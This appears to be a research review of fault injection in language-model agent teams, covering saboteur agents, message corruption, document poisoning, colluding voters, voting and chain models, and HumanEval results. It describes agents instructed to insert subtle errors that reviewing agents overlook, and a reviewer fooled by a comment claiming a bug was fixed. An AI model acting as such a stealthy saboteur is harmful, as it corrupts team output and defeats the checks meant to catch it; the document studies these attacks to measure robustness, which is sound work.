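# How the accuracy of language-model agent teams falls as injected errors and faulty agents increase

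## How faults are put into a team and how the damage is measured

A language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question or following an instruction. A language-model agent is a model with standing instructions that give it a role, and often with tools such as a search engine or a way to run code. In an agent team, several agents exchange messages and produce one result. Developers build these teams to write software, solve mathematical problems, translate, and judge texts, hoping that agents that divide the work or check one another will make fewer mistakes than one agent alone. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, teams scored an average of 52.8 out of 100 across four kinds of task, against 48.0 for a single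 agent.

In a team, errors can also spread from one agent to another. Researchers study this by fault injection, a method that engineers have long used on computers and networks. They deliberately damage a chosen part and count how often the final result is still right. They then plot accuracy against the amount of damage, mainly to see how steeply accuracy falls and whether there is a collapse point, the amount of damage beyond which it falls abruptly instead of gradually.

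Suppose a team has two agents, a coder who writes a function and a reviewer who either approves it or sends it back. The function takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and should return True if the balance ever drops below zero. This problem comes from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small programming tasks. The coder's version returns False on the line that should return True. In a trace that Huang and colleagues print, the reviewer spots this bug. When the same wrong line has a comment added to mark the bug as corrected, the reviewer approves it.

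### Three team forms

In a chain, messages travel one way, for example from a coder to a tester, which then passes on the result. In a group of peers, every agent talks to every other. In a group with a leader or judge, one agent collects the others' output and decides. Many teams of the last two kinds work by debate. The agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer.

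A team's structure determines which agents can still catch a mistake. In a chain, no agent can catch an error once it gets past the tester at the end, whereas a judge usually has a competing answer to compare with the wrong one. However, papers use the same names for different structures. The "Flat" team in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a chain with a second, direct path from the working agent to the deciding agent. The paper's "Hierarchical" team is a supervisor with a single worker, so the supervisor has no competing answer to compare. Results for these teams do not transfer to teams of the same name in Huang's experiments.

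### Four ways to make an agent faulty

The simplest way to make an agent faulty is to rewrite its instructions. A coding agent, for example, still writes code but is told to include mistakes that another agent will overlook. Huang and colleagues automated the rewriting with a tool called AutoTransform. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debating teams, replaced the instructions of chosen members with orders to put forward wrong answers. Both methods produce a fairly realistic saboteur that makes errors suited to the task and can defend them when challenged.

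Experimenters who instruct agents to sabotage a team have little control over how much sabotage takes place. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their instructions as the conversation grew, and to give in when other agents asked for corrections. GPT-4o, a later model, followed the instructions better, and the average loss rose from 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 18.2. When the experimenters altered messages directly, the losses were similar, at 12.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.3 for GPT-4o. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o was better at sabotage, so comparing models by instructing agents changes the amount of sabotage as well as the team.

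A program placed between the coder and the tester can alter messages without making the coder itself faulty. Huang's version, AutoInject, selects messages at a set rate and has a language model replace a set share of their lines with wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues intercepted messages at the same point, after the sender had finished and before the receiver read them, and withheld, delayed, truncated or falsified them. They also sent their clean runs through the interceptor with the alterations switched off, so the two conditions differed only in the fault.

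Injecting errors gives more control over the amount, kind and location of the error than any other method. It imitates a determined saboteur less well, because a coder agent that works properly will repair the injected line when the tester reports a problem. An injected error can occasionally raise accuracy. In one trace from Huang and colleagues, the team corrected an injected error along with a genuine one that was already there.

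A third method is to corrupt an agent's sources without altering the agent or its messages. Liu and colleagues planted three invented documents about a Nobel Prize in the collections of three out of five agents. This controls exactly which agent receives which falsehood, but the agent may not accept it, and even if it does, the team may not. In that run, all three agents adopted the false name, but the deciding agent returned the right one because the other two agents supplied better evidence.

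How much an injected error lowers accuracy depends heavily on which agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors either into material shared by the whole team or into one agent's input. Averaged over six team designs, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, and by roughly 2 to 4 points when only one did. Recording the dose only as "one false passage" would not distinguish the two experiments.

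Finally, the experimenter can give the coder's job to a weaker model and rely on its natural errors, which are the sort a cheap component would bring into a real product. In Huang's tests, a single GPT-3.5 agent solved 58% of the HumanEval problems and a single GPT-4o agent solved 79%. A GPT-3.5 coder in an otherwise GPT-4o team might therefore double the share of failing first drafts, from 21% to 42%. To set that share at 30%, the experimenter would have to find another model. The errors will also be concentrated in the hard problems, where the tester probably helps least. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used only one model in each team, so their results are only indirect evidence about this kind of fault.

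### The dose asked for and the dose received

Three quantities describe how much error an experimenter injects into a team. The message error rate, Pm, is the probability that the experimenter corrupts a given message from a faulty agent. The within-message error rate, Pe, is the share of lines or sentences in a corrupted message that contain errors. The faulty count, f, is the number of faulty agents in a team of n.

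Suppose the coder sends ten messages of ten lines each. If 40% of messages are corrupted (Pm = 0.4) and 20% of the lines in each corrupted message are wrong (Pe = 0.2), then on average four messages contain two wrong lines each, for a total of eight. Swapping the two rates also gives eight wrong lines, but in only two messages, where the tester is more likely to notice a problem. A careful report therefore gives both rates, because their product doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

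A count of faulty agents also needs a description of how they behave. Three faulty agents out of five may collude, all pushing the same wrong answer, or act independently, each choosing its own. Liu and colleagues tested both, along with agents that send different answers to different teammates, which computer scientists class as a Byzantine fault.

All these numbers are intended amounts of error, which can differ greatly from what reaches the team when faults are introduced by rewriting agents' instructions. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors into 20% of their lines of code, but on average only 1.56% of the lines contained errors. When the agents were told to put errors into 40% of lines, the average was 9.49%, with individual results ranging from zero to 90%.

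Doubling the requested error rate multiplied the errors the agents made by six. Accuracy might fall in a straight line with those errors, but on a chart of accuracy against the requested rate, the curve would stay nearly flat and then bend sharply downward, which looks like a collapse point.

Intercepting messages brings the faults a team receives closer to those planned, but some differences remain. Of the 16,200 faults that Zhou and colleagues scheduled, 15,882 reached their target. In the other 318 cases, the run ended before the relevant message came up, and they rightly left these out of the analysis. Rounding also changes the error rate, because 20% of a four-line function is less than one line, so the coder's message has errors in either none of its lines or 25% of them.

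Wrong lines of code also differ in how much harm they do. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 injected coding errors by type and counted 23 indexing or range errors and six infinite loops. An infinite loop keeps the function from finishing on any input that reaches it, while an off-by-one boundary may affect only one test case.

A longer task also exposes a team to more faults at the same fault rate. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which studies tool-calling systems rather than teams, the fault rate applies to each step that uses a tool. If every step independently has a 0.2 chance of a fault, a one-step task has a 20% chance of a fault, while a five-step task has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of at least one. Similarly, a coder and tester who go back and forth five times receive more errors on average than a pair who finish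 in one exchange at the same Pm.

Even the count of faulty agents can be inaccurate, because an agent told to answer wrongly may answer correctly. Liu and colleagues print the log of a debate about the highest-grossing film worldwide. Three of the five agents were told to give wrong answers of their own choosing, but one of them opened with *Avatar*, which was correct. The team therefore gave two wrong answers in the opening round, although all three faulty agents had settled on *Titanic* by the end.

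### Measuring the damage

For most tasks, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of problems the team gets right. A HumanEval function counts as right if it passes the tests that come with the problem. For translation, a scoring program grades each sentence instead, and the result is the average grade.

Three measures compare a clean team with a faulty one:

- accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under faults, in percentage points
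- relative drop = accuracy drop ÷ clean accuracy
- attack success rate = tasks right when clean and wrong under faults ÷ tasks right when clean

Zhou and colleagues use the last measure, which they call clean-conditional loss. Its advantage is that it excludes tasks the team would have failed anyway.

The same attack can seem more or less damaging depending on the measure. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 28.30% on 100 questions when three of five agents collude. That rate is consistent with a team that answered 53 questions correctly without the attack and got 15 of those wrong under it. If the attacked team gained no other correct answers, its accuracy fell from 53% to 38%, a drop of 15 points. If it also correctly answered five of the 47 questions it had missed before, its accuracy fell to 43%, a drop of 10 points, or 19% in relative terms. The attack success rate is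 28% in both cases.

Part of an attack success rate may be due to chance. Agents that choose their words with some randomness will, on a second attempt, miss a few questions they first got right, even if nobody interferes. In an accuracy drop, lucky gains offset these losses, but the attack success rate counts only the losses. Liu and colleagues provide a rough estimate of this effect. When the same number of faulty agents were given a goal other than changing the answer, such as running up costs, the rate was between 1.89% and 3.77%, or one or two questions out of 53, which is well below the 28%.

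The task with the larger drop can also depend on whether the drop is absolute or relative. Under rewritten instructions, Huang's GPT-3.5 teams fell from 64.7 to 44.9 in coding and from 30.1 to 19.5 in mathematics. Coding lost more points (19.9 against 10.6), but mathematics lost a larger share of its original score (35% against 31%). The absolute drop matters more when deciding whether to deploy a team, because it gives the number of extra failures per hundred tasks, while the relative drop better shows how much of the team's ability survives.

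All of these measures need the runs that survived a fault as well as the runs that failed. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs or outputs of agents in successful runs and kept only the 9,533 altered runs that then failed. This collection suits their purpose of training models to trace a failure to the responsible agent, but it can't be used to calculate accuracy under faults because it leaves out the altered runs that still succeeded.

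### How much of a difference is noise

A test set is a sample of possible problems, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n independent problems. At 60% accuracy on the 164 HumanEval problems, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/164), or about 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so a measured 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 52% to 68%.

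Small tests give much less precise results. Huang and colleagues used 50 questions for mathematics, so each answer changes accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the standard error at 60% accuracy is 6.9 points. When two members of one of their mathematics teams were faulty, accuracy was 14% for one pair of roles and 12% for another, a difference of one question.

Comparing clean and faulty runs problem by problem measures the drop more precisely than comparing their overall scores, which adds the noise of both. Suppose that, of the 164 problems, the coder and tester solve 16 only without faults and 6 only with them. The net drop is 10 problems, or 6.1 points. If the two scores are near 60% and treated as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about 5.4 points and could easily be chance. Pairing the results by problem reduces the standard error to 2.8 points, because the difference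 then depends only on the 22 problems whose result changed. The drop is now a little over twice its standard error, which is decent evidence of a real effect. Published averages seldom allow this calculation, because it requires the result for each problem in both conditions.

Repeating the same tasks improves precision less than running the same number of new tasks. Zhou and colleagues applied 15,882 faults, all to the same 100 tasks, which they reused across models, team forms, fault types and three repetitions. If every run were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 100 independent tasks and one run each, it would be 5 points. The actual standard error is between the two and depends on how similar the runs of one task are, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

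## What simple models predict for the accuracy curve

Teams that vote and teams that work in a chain should lose accuracy in opposite patterns. Simple arithmetic shows why, and how agents would have to behave for accuracy to collapse.

### A team that votes

Suppose five agents judge whether a function is correct, and the team returns the majority verdict. Each honest agent is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The f faulty agents always vote for the wrong verdict. The team is therefore right only when at least three of the 5 − f honest agents are right.

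- With f = 0, the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes are 20.48%, 40.96% and 32.77%, which add up to 94.2%.
- With f = 1, at least three of the four honest agents must be right: 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 81.9%.
- With f = 2, all three honest agents must be right: 0.8³ = 51.2%.
- With f = 3, only two honest agents remain, so accuracy is 0%.

For any odd team size n and honest accuracy p, the formula is

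accuracy = Σ C(n − f, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − f − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n − f,

where C(n − f, j) counts the ways to choose which j honest agents are right.

The first faulty agent lowers accuracy by 12 points, the second by another 31 and the third by another 51. A clean team often has one or two more correct votes than it needs, so one bad vote often doesn't change the result. Once the team has no spare correct votes, another bad vote does change it.

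Larger teams stay accurate up to a higher share of faulty agents, then lose accuracy more steeply. In a very large team with a share s of faulty agents, the share of right votes is almost exactly p(1 − s), and the team is right as long as this exceeds one half. With p = 0.8, accuracy collapses when s passes 37.5%. A team of 101 would be right more than 95% of the time with 30 faulty agents, but less than 3% of the time with 45. A team of five has only four points on its curve from its clean score to zero, too few to tell a steep slope from a jump.

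Many tasks, such as adding numbers, have more than two possible answers, so the most common answer can win without a majority. If three faulty agents collude, their shared wrong answer always outvotes the two honest agents. If each faulty agent picks a different wrong answer, the honest agents win by two votes to one when both are right. The table assumes that honest agents who err also give different wrong answers, and that the team breaks ties at random.

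| Team accuracy, five agents | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Open question, colluding faults | 99.5% | 97.8% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Open question, independent faults | 99.5% | 97.8% | 91.5% | 70.4% | 16.0% |

A team that insists on a strict majority loses this protection, because two votes out of five are not enough.

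### When honest agents share mistakes

The clean team's 94.2% accuracy is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that the theorem assumes two options and voters who are equally competent, more often right than wrong, and independent. Independence means that one agent's mistake on a question doesn't make another agent more likely to get it wrong.

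Language models badly violate the assumption that voters err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The right answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. Nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item.

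Kohli converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent voters, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Grouping the sentences by how much the annotators disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups, so ambiguous sentences might explain only a small part of the overlap. The shortfall was smaller on two other sets of sentences, at 14.0 and 7.6 points.

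Extra voters cannot remove a mistake that they share. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the error rate that remains however many voters a team adds:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying tendencies to err. The estimates of ρ come from 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks. Between freely available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that value, a vote among an unlimited number of agents, each 80% accurate, would be only 86% accurate. Repeated samples from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, so voting among them would barely improve accuracy.

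Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues built each team from a single model, so this matters for their fault experiments. In the extreme case where all honest agents make identical mistakes, a five-agent team scores 80% with zero, one or two faulty agents and 0% with three. Shared mistakes therefore lower accuracy when no agents are faulty and make it fall more abruptly as faulty agents are added. If a team's accuracy barely changes with the first two faulty agents, the reason may be that its honest agents make the same mistakes.

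Disagreement among agents is also weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often at least two voters are on each side. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time split this way on about 61% of questions, although their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. By the same formula, the clean five-agent team splits three to two on about a quarter of its questions.

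### A team that works in a chain

In a chain, work passes through k steps. Suppose an error enters at each step with probability q, and the next agent repairs it with probability c before passing the work on. A step does lasting damage only if an error enters and survives, which has probability q(1 − c). If the steps are independent and no agent repairs an old error later,

accuracy = (1 − q(1 − c))^k

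With four steps and q = 0.2, accuracy is 0.8⁴ = 41% if agents repair no errors and 0.9⁴ = 66% if they repair half of them. These figures assume a chain that is always right when there are no faults. If errors are equally likely on easy and hard problems, a real chain's accuracy is its fault-free accuracy multiplied by these figures. A chain that solves 79% of its problems without faults would then solve about 32% at q = 0.2 with no repair.

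To compare the chain with the vote, let each of the five voters independently turn faulty on a set share of the two-option questions.

| Fault rate per step or voter | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 94.2% | 86.2% | 74.9% | 61.1% | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Chain of four, no repair | 100% | 65.6% | 41.0% | 24.0% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Chain of four, half repaired | 100% | 81.5% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 41.0% | 31.6% |

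With voting, accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster. It drops 8 points over the first 10% of faults and 15 points between 30% and 40%. The unrepaired chain loses 34 points over the first 10% and only 7 over the last 10%, because later errors increasingly hit work that is already wrong. In such a chain, accuracy falls fastest at the very start and has no collapse point, so an experiment whose lowest injected fault rate is 20% would miss the steepest part of the curve.

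The vote is also less accurate here than with a fixed number of faulty agents. At a fault rate of 20%, one agent in five is faulty on average, but accuracy is 74.9% instead of 81.9% because two or three agents are faulty at once on some questions. The average number of faulty agents is therefore not enough to predict the loss of accuracy.

Because q and 1 − c enter the chain formula only as a product, repairing half the errors has the same effect as halving the fault rate. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a shallow curve comes from good reviewers or from few errors reaching them. The formula also assumes that c is constant. If a tester notices a badly broken function more easily than a subtly broken one, c rises with the within-message error rate, and the curve flattens sooner.

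*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) tested a related formula on 1,012 records of real agent teams without injected faults. If each hand-off independently goes off target with probability q, a run with h hand-offs has at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^h. Failures became more common as hand-offs increased, and q was estimated at about 6%. At that rate, 78% of runs with four hand-offs would have no failures, compared with 41% of runs with fourteen. The support is thin, though, because only one of the five software frameworks showed a clear rise by itself, and runs in three of them varied too little in length to test the formula.

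### Corrections and corruptions

Both models leave out something that real exchanges do, which is to fix an agent's own honest mistakes. The two-rate model counts this benefit along with the harm. If a is accuracy before an exchange,

new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × correction rate − a × corruption rate

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the exchange makes right, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The corruption rate has the same form as the attack success rate.

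Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had two freely available models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each then solved them again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2 alone got 419 right. After seeing Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones:

0.838 + 0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272 = 0.674

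In the reverse exchange, Mistral started with 173 right answers, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong ones and corrupted only 10:

0.346 + 0.654 × 0.804 − 0.346 × 0.058 = 0.852

Mistral was much weaker at these problems, so the exchange that harmed Llama 3.2 resembles a team with a naturally faulty member. Mistral had no instructions to sabotage anything, but its solutions still lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy by 16 points.

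An exchange helps only if the correction rate exceeds a/(1 − a) times the corruption rate, where a is the accuracy before the exchange. That multiplier is 3 when accuracy starts at 75% and 19 when it starts at 95%, because a more accurate agent has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to corrupt. For Llama 3.2 the multiplier was 5.2, so with a corruption rate of 27.2% it would have needed a correction rate of 141% to break even, which is impossible.

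The equation is exact for the answers that produced the rates, because it only counts them. It is less reliable for predicting other answers, and rates measured on one task are a poor guide to another. When Reitich applied rates from some problems to new ones with the same mix of difficulty, the predictions for Mistral missed by 0.8 points on average. When each new set contained only one level of difficulty, the average miss was 7.1 points, or 3.8 when he used separate rates for each level.

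Teams that debate repeat the exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows that if both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy moves steadily toward

correction rate ÷ (correction rate + corruption rate)

With a correction rate of 0.4 and a corruption rate of 0.1, a team that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 85%, then 82.5%, and eventually settles at 80%. If faults raise the corruption rate to 0.2, accuracy settles at 67%, and if they raise it to 0.4, accuracy settles at 50%. The accuracy curve flattens as faults increase, much as it does for a chain.

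A debate can collapse only if agents are more likely to go wrong when more of their teammates are wrong. There is some evidence that they are. In a test with five copies of a small model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that agents whose four teammates all shared their wrong answer abandoned it only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when messages from unrelated problems replaced the debate. On a set of exam questions, all five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of items, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

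A toy calculation shows how imitation could make accuracy collapse. In a very large team facing a two-option question, each honest agent asks three random members in every round and adopts the majority's answer. A share s of members is faulty and always gives the wrong answer. If honest accuracy is h, a random member is right with probability x = (1 − s)h, and honest accuracy in the next round is 3x² − 2x³. Starting from 80%, honest accuracy eventually rises to 93% if 10% of members are faulty, but falls to zero if 12% are. After three rounds the two teams would still be at 83% and 76%, so a short debate could end before the collapse is visible.

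### The one-third limit

The best-known threshold for faulty members comes from research on reliable computers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Any general, including the commander, may be a traitor who tells different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

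Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander said "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which because the messages are the same in both cases. With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. Tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third may be faulty. A team of five can therefore tolerate only one traitor, since tolerating two takes seven. This limit doesn't apply if the generals can sign messages in a way that nobody can forge.

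The theorem does not imply that accuracy should drop when the faulty share reaches one third, because it concerns whether honest members agree, not whether their answer is right. A five-agent team with one faulty member is within the limit, but its majority vote on a two-option question is still wrong 18% of the time. A team with two faulty members is outside the limit, but if a program collects the votes and shows everyone the same count, the honest agents will still accept the same result. On an open question with independent faults, that result is right 91.5% of the time.

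Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from leading the others into a bad plan, but they deliberately left "bad" undefined. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is really bad. This is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but not for a coding team. If two honest agents correctly call a function broken and a third calls it sound, two faulty votes to approve are enough to pass the broken function.

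### How much communication a search needs

A team can also fail because its members share too little. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, study agents looking for a hidden combination, such as the settings that make a program fail. In each round, every surviving partial guess branches into b longer ones. Agents test some of their guesses and report the results to d teammates, who discard any guesses that the reports rule out. If one teammate's reports eliminate a given wrong guess with probability u, the number of wrong guesses multiplies in each round by about

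b × (1 − u)^d

The critical communication degree is the d at which this multiplier equals one. Wrong guesses grow in number below this degree and die out above it. With b = 2 and u = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.06 with reports from six teammates and 0.96 with reports from seven.

The theory predicts no such balance for guessing a password, where one failed guess gives no information about the others, or for a search whose steps must happen in a fixed order. When a search branches like a tree, deeper searches need more communication because a report helps only agents on the same branch. If many guesses share a part, ruling out that part removes all of them, so deeper searches need less communication. The change from failure to success is gradual in short searches and became sharper in simulations as searches grew longer.

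Zheng and colleagues tested only searches with recurring parts, using teams of 40. Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory closely, with agreement scores of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Four language models gave mixed results. In the table, "automatic reports" means software passed on every test result, and "chosen reports" means the agents could withhold or misstate results.

| Critical communication degree | Predicted | Automatic reports | Chosen reports |
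|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzle | 6.1 | 6.4 to 6.9 | 7.1 to 16.0 |
| Software settings | 10.9 | 10.1 to 12.9 | 12.9 to 29.2 |
| Physical law | 6.1 | 8.2 to 11.0 | 8.5 to 17.1 |

The theory therefore works reasonably well on two of the three tasks when software handles the reporting, but it often fails when agents decide what to share. The measurements are fairly coarse. They cover sharing with 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 teammates, so a critical degree of 6.4 is an interpolation between no communication and eight teammates, based on six versions of each task.

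Withheld reports act like dropped messages in a fault experiment, so losing half of them should roughly double the number of teammates an agent needs, called the critical degree. Agents using Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, shared 51.5% of their negative results. Their critical degree nearly doubled on the puzzle, from 6.6 to 12.8, but rose only from 12.8 to 17.7 on the software task.

When GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, spent more effort on reasoning, its agents more often chose the same promising guesses. On the software task, the average number of different parts they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, and the critical degree usually rose. The extra reasoning did not bring the agents closer to the theory, but individual agents completed the search at least as often as before. A team can therefore move away from the predicted threshold without getting worse at the task.

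## Corrupting a set share of messages in coding teams

Huang and colleagues measured how the accuracy of coding teams changes with the message error rate and the within-message error rate. They tested six teams, each with one faulty agent, on the 164 HumanEval problems and presented the results in 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Every agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of teams built today.

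### The six teams

| Team | Form | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | chain | 5 | code engineer | test engineer |
| Self-collab | chain | 3 | coder | tester |
| Camel | peers | 2 | assistant | user |
| SPP | peers | 2 to 5 | programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | debate with a judge | 3 | one debater | judge |
| AgentVerse | group with a leader | 4 | solver | critic |

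MetaGPT uses fixed procedures to imitate a software company, and Self-collab divides the work among an analyst, a coder and a tester. In Camel, a "user" agent gives an "assistant" agent one instruction at a time until the function is finished. SPP has a single model play all the roles. In MAD, two debaters each write a function and defend it before a judge. AgentVerse recruits experts to suit the task and has a critic check the solver's work.

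The faulty agent always writes code, and the other agents aren't told that it is faulty. Huang and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. This removes most of the variation in the agents' own answers, but which messages and lines receive errors still varies.

### How AutoInject corrupts a message

Suppose the coder writes a ten-line function, Pm is 0.4 and Pe is 0.2. AutoInject then works as follows:

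1. The coder writes its message as usual, with its normal instructions.
2. AutoInject intercepts the message and selects it for corruption with a probability of 40%.
3. If it selects the message, it takes two of the ten lines.
4. GPT-3.5 receives a description of the task, the type of error wanted and the chosen line, and rewrites the line so that it is wrong.
5. The new lines replace the old ones, and the message goes on to the next agent.

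If nobody specifies the rates, AutoInject corrupts every message (Pm = 1.0) and a fifth of the lines in each (Pe = 0.2).

A tester that notices a wrong line can ask the coder to fix it, and the coder will usually try because its instructions are unchanged. At Pm = 0.2, the corrected function has an 80% chance of reaching the other agents without new errors. At Pm = 1.0, AutoInject damages every correction, so the team can recover only if another agent repairs the code or the new errors are harmless.

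The messages that AutoInject leaves unchanged still differ from those a clean team would have sent, because the coder has already read complaints about earlier errors. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) describes the same problem in a coordination game for five agents. A program reverses the public choices of corrupted agents and records both the original and reversed choices. The original choices cannot replace a clean run, because agents make them after reading earlier reversed choices. A clean score therefore has to come from separate runs, as it does in Huang's experiment.

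### Why AutoTransform cannot set the dose

AutoTransform, the tool that rewrites an agent's instructions, first identifies the agent's task. It then lists ways to get that task subtly wrong and adds them to the instructions. Its prompt includes a warning that guards will read the agent's output, so the errors must be hard to identify.

The requirement to be stealthy makes it hard to hold an agent to a fixed error rate. A coding agent that must spoil 40% of its lines can hardly keep the errors subtle, and no program checks that it has spoiled that many. Huang and colleagues report that some transformed agents made no errors at all because they had to be stealthy. AutoTransform gives so little control over the error rate that they used only AutoInject to measure accuracy at a series of set rates.

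### The measured curve

The table gives each team's accuracy in per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives the average share of the faulty agent's lines that contain errors. Huang and colleagues do not use this figure.

| Pm | Pe | Pm × Pe | MetaGPT | Self-collab | Camel | SPP | MAD | AgentVerse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50.00 | 76.20 | 62.20 | 65.20 | 62.20 | 72.60 | 64.73 |
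| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 52.44 | 68.29 | 57.32 | 54.90 | 60.98 | 69.51 | 60.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% | 38.41 | 65.85 | 50.00 | 41.46 | 58.53 | 63.41 | 52.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 46.34 | 39.02 | 57.90 | 47.00 | 59.15 | 68.90 | 53.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 36.02 | 51.22 | 47.56 | 37.80 | 49.76 | 62.80 | 47.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 50.60 | 41.46 | 56.10 | 45.70 | 61.59 | 67.07 | 53.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 26.80 | 40.90 | 29.27 | 34.80 | 53.70 | 49.40 | 39.15 |
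| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 15.90 | 25.00 | 18.90 | 18.90 | 52.27 | 48.17 | 29.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 6.70 | 18.29 | 10.40 | 15.90 | 47.39 | 37.80 | 22.75 |

For Pm = 1.0 and Pe = 0.2, this table gives an average of 39.15 instead of the 48.44 that Huang and colleagues print. Their six team scores average 39.15, and their comparison of error types also uses that figure. With the misprinted average, accuracy would seem to stay at about 48% as the dose rose from 12% to 20%, then fall by almost 19 points at the next dose, wrongly suggesting a sudden collapse.

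With the corrected value, the averages look like this:

```
Average accuracy (%) against Pm × Pe (%)

64 |o
60 |    o
56 |
52 |        o   o
48 |            o
44 |
40 |                    o
36 |
32 |
28 |                                        o
24 |                                                            o
20 +-------------------------------------------------------------
    0         10        20        30        40        50        60
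```

Average team accuracy falls steeply at first and then more slowly, with no point at which it collapses. It drops 25.6 points as the share of wrong lines rises from 0 to 20%, and only another 16.4 points as the share rises from 20% to 60%. This roughly matches the chain model's prediction, in which later errors increasingly affect work that is already broken.

Accuracy falls 3.5 points less in the first step, from 0% to 4% of messages corrupted, than in the second, but this difference is too small to show that teams can absorb a few errors without losing accuracy. The standard error of each average is about 1.6 points if the six teams' results are unrelated and up to 3.8 points if the teams succeed and fail on the same problems, and the difference between the steps combines the noise of three averages.

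Most of the flattening comes from the within-message error rate, Pe. If Pe stays at 0.2 and Pm rises from zero to 1.0, accuracy falls almost in a straight line, with the three middle scores less than 2 points from a line between the two end scores. An exponential decline, which starts steeper and gradually flattens, fits about equally well. If Pm stays at 1.0 instead, making the first 20% of lines wrong lowers accuracy by 25.6 points, the next 20% by 9.3 and the 20% after that by 7.1. This is probably because one wrong line is often enough to break a function, so further wrong lines in the same function do little more damage.

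Corrupting a small share of the coder's lines is enough to cancel the benefit of having a team. The average team beats a single reliable GPT-3.5 agent's score of 58% when no errors are injected, and still does when 4% of lines are corrupted. At 8%, it scores about 5 points lower than the single agent.

### More faulty messages or more errors per message

Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. A fair test compares settings with the same total dose of errors. At a dose of 8%, the averages are almost identical, 52.94 with more faulty messages and 53.05 with more errors per message. At 12%, they are 47.53 and 53.75 respectively, which supports the conclusion.

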